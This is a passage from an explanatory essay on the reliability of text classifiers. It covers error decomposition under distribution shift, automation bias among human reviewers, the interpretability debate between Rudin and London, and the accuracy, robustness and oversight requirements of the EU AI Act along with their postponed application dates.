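The overall error rate rises from 11% to 25.5%. On the shared comments, it is 12.5% with the old labels and 17.5% with the new ones. Of the 14.5-point rise, therefore, 1.5 points come from a larger share of sarcasm, 5 from a changed standard for labeling sarcastic comments, and 8 mostly from slang absent from the classifier's training data.

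Cai and colleagues suggest a different repair for each part. For the first, the developer can reweight the old training data to resemble the new inputs. Reweighting won't help with the second, so the developer has to label new data or add information, such as the forum's rules, that makes the relation stable again. For the third, the developer should collect and label the unfamiliar kinds of text.

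Real texts don't come sorted into three kinds, so the method trains another classifier to tell old texts from new ones, then gives more weight to old texts that look new and new texts that look old. It needs labels from both sources, though fewer than training a new classifier would. Cai and colleagues tested it on census data and satellite images. It may work less well on text, because a strong network can often tell two websites apart almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any texts to compare that could have come from either.

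The result also depends on what the inputs include. If they don't identify the speaker, a change in who is writing looks like a change in the relation between text and label, as with reclaimed slurs.

An average can also hide a large drop in performance for a few people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method called SHIFT that first looks for subgroups with a large drop and then for the variables that explain it. An expert has to set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop worth reporting.

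### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many operators rely on a person to check the classifier's decisions. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful texts and a reviewer working alone misses 1 in 10. If their mistakes were independent and the reviewer read everything, together they would miss 1 in 1,000. But if the reviewer sees the filter's answer first and corrects only 3 in 10 of the filter's misses, together they would miss 7 in 1,000.

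Experiments show that people do defer to a model in this way, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Explanations of the predictions highlighted regions of the X-ray.

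| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have helped clinicians notice that a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image, but the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. The cases were also short and artificial, and clinicians with a real patient can order more tests.

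In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People and the model together did better than either alone, but highlighting influential words did not clearly improve results over showing the model's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

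Reviewers may be less likely to accept a model's mistakes if they decide before seeing its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that made people think first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. Their task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect on moderators or doctors may differ. An operator can measure overreliance directly by adding texts that the classifier is known to mislabel to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they correct.

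### Should opaque models be allowed at all?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes settings instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, while any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

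The ban she proposes is conditional. It would rule out an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

The philosopher Alex John London puts tested accuracy ahead of explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Trials justified these treatments, while plausible theories have often misled doctors. He would therefore require careful testing of a model's accuracy for a specific task and population, and restrict the model to that task and population.

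A case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 supports Rudin's side. A readable model of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively. Testing on records from the same hospitals would have supported the rule, but doctors who read it saw at once that using it to send such patients home would be dangerous. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for text classifiers, because a drug acts in much the same way in the next hospital, while a shortcut's correlation with the label can reverse there.

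Defenders of London's position can accommodate this by requiring new tests for each hospital and period. They can also question how often Rudin's condition holds for text. The most readable text classifier is a list of weighted words, and Majhi and colleagues' word-based jailbreak filter missed most attacks from new sources. A list with thousands of weights is also hard to read, though a developer could quickly see from it that "Muslim" counted towards toxicity.

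If a readable model does as well on external and later texts, both arguments favour it or at least allow it. If it does worse, choosing it means accepting more errors, but the limits of attribution make it unwise to choose an opaque model in the hope of explaining it afterwards. London's argument for opaque models is strongest when only the outcome matters, as with a filter that sends notes to a doctor for a second look. It is weaker when someone has a right to contest the decision, because a student accused of submitting AI-written work, for example, can't answer the claim that the detector is usually right.

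### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, rather than the share of correct answers. The Act sets no minimum level, and providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must choose and justify their own measures. They must also document the expected accuracy overall and for the groups on which the system will be used.

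The robustness requirement is just as open-ended. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning after release must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into training. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes compliance checks that include stress tests, monitoring for data changes, and a calibration review. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedures and leave the acceptable error rate to providers and regulators.

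Article 14 separately requires human oversight, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists automation bias among the risks it addresses. Providers that breach their obligations, including Article 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026).

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed it because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. It is 2 August 2028 for products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these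 dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

Software that reads clinical notes could fall under the later date if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Annex III doesn't list ordinary content moderation, so Article 15 generally won't apply to a social network's toxicity filter.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage a company from redesigning an ageing classifier.
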